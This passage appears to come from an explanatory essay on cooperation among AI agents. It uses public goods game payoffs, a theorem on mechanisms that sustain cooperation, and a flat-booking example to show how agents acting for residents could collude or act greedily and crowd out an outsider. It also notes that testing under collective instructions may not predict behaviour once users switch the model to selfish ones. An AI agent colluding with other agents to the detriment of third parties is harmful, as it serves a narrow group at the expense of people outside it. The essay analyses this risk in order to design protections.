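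The payoffs help explain why. In their public goods game, a player who keeps one unit gains 1, while a player who contributes it gets back 2 divided by the size of the group. Keeping the unit therefore earns 0.5 more than contributing it in a group of four, and 0.97 more in a group of 64. A model might behave well under collective instructions in a test before release, but its users might then switch to selfish instructions.

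This is a strong reason to change the rules as well as the models. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each, in principle, sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to the result of selfish play. But the same mechanisms can sustain a cartel, because the proof doesn't account for effects on anyone except the players.

Rules that protect outsiders need a different design. If the booking system limited each flat to ninety minutes on a Saturday morning, Anna and Ben could use at most three of the four hours, leaving one for Carla, whether their agents acted greedily, generously or in collusion. But the limit would waste time on mornings when nobody else needed the bay. Testing the agents with and without the limit before release would show the building manager whether the protection was worth the wasted time.
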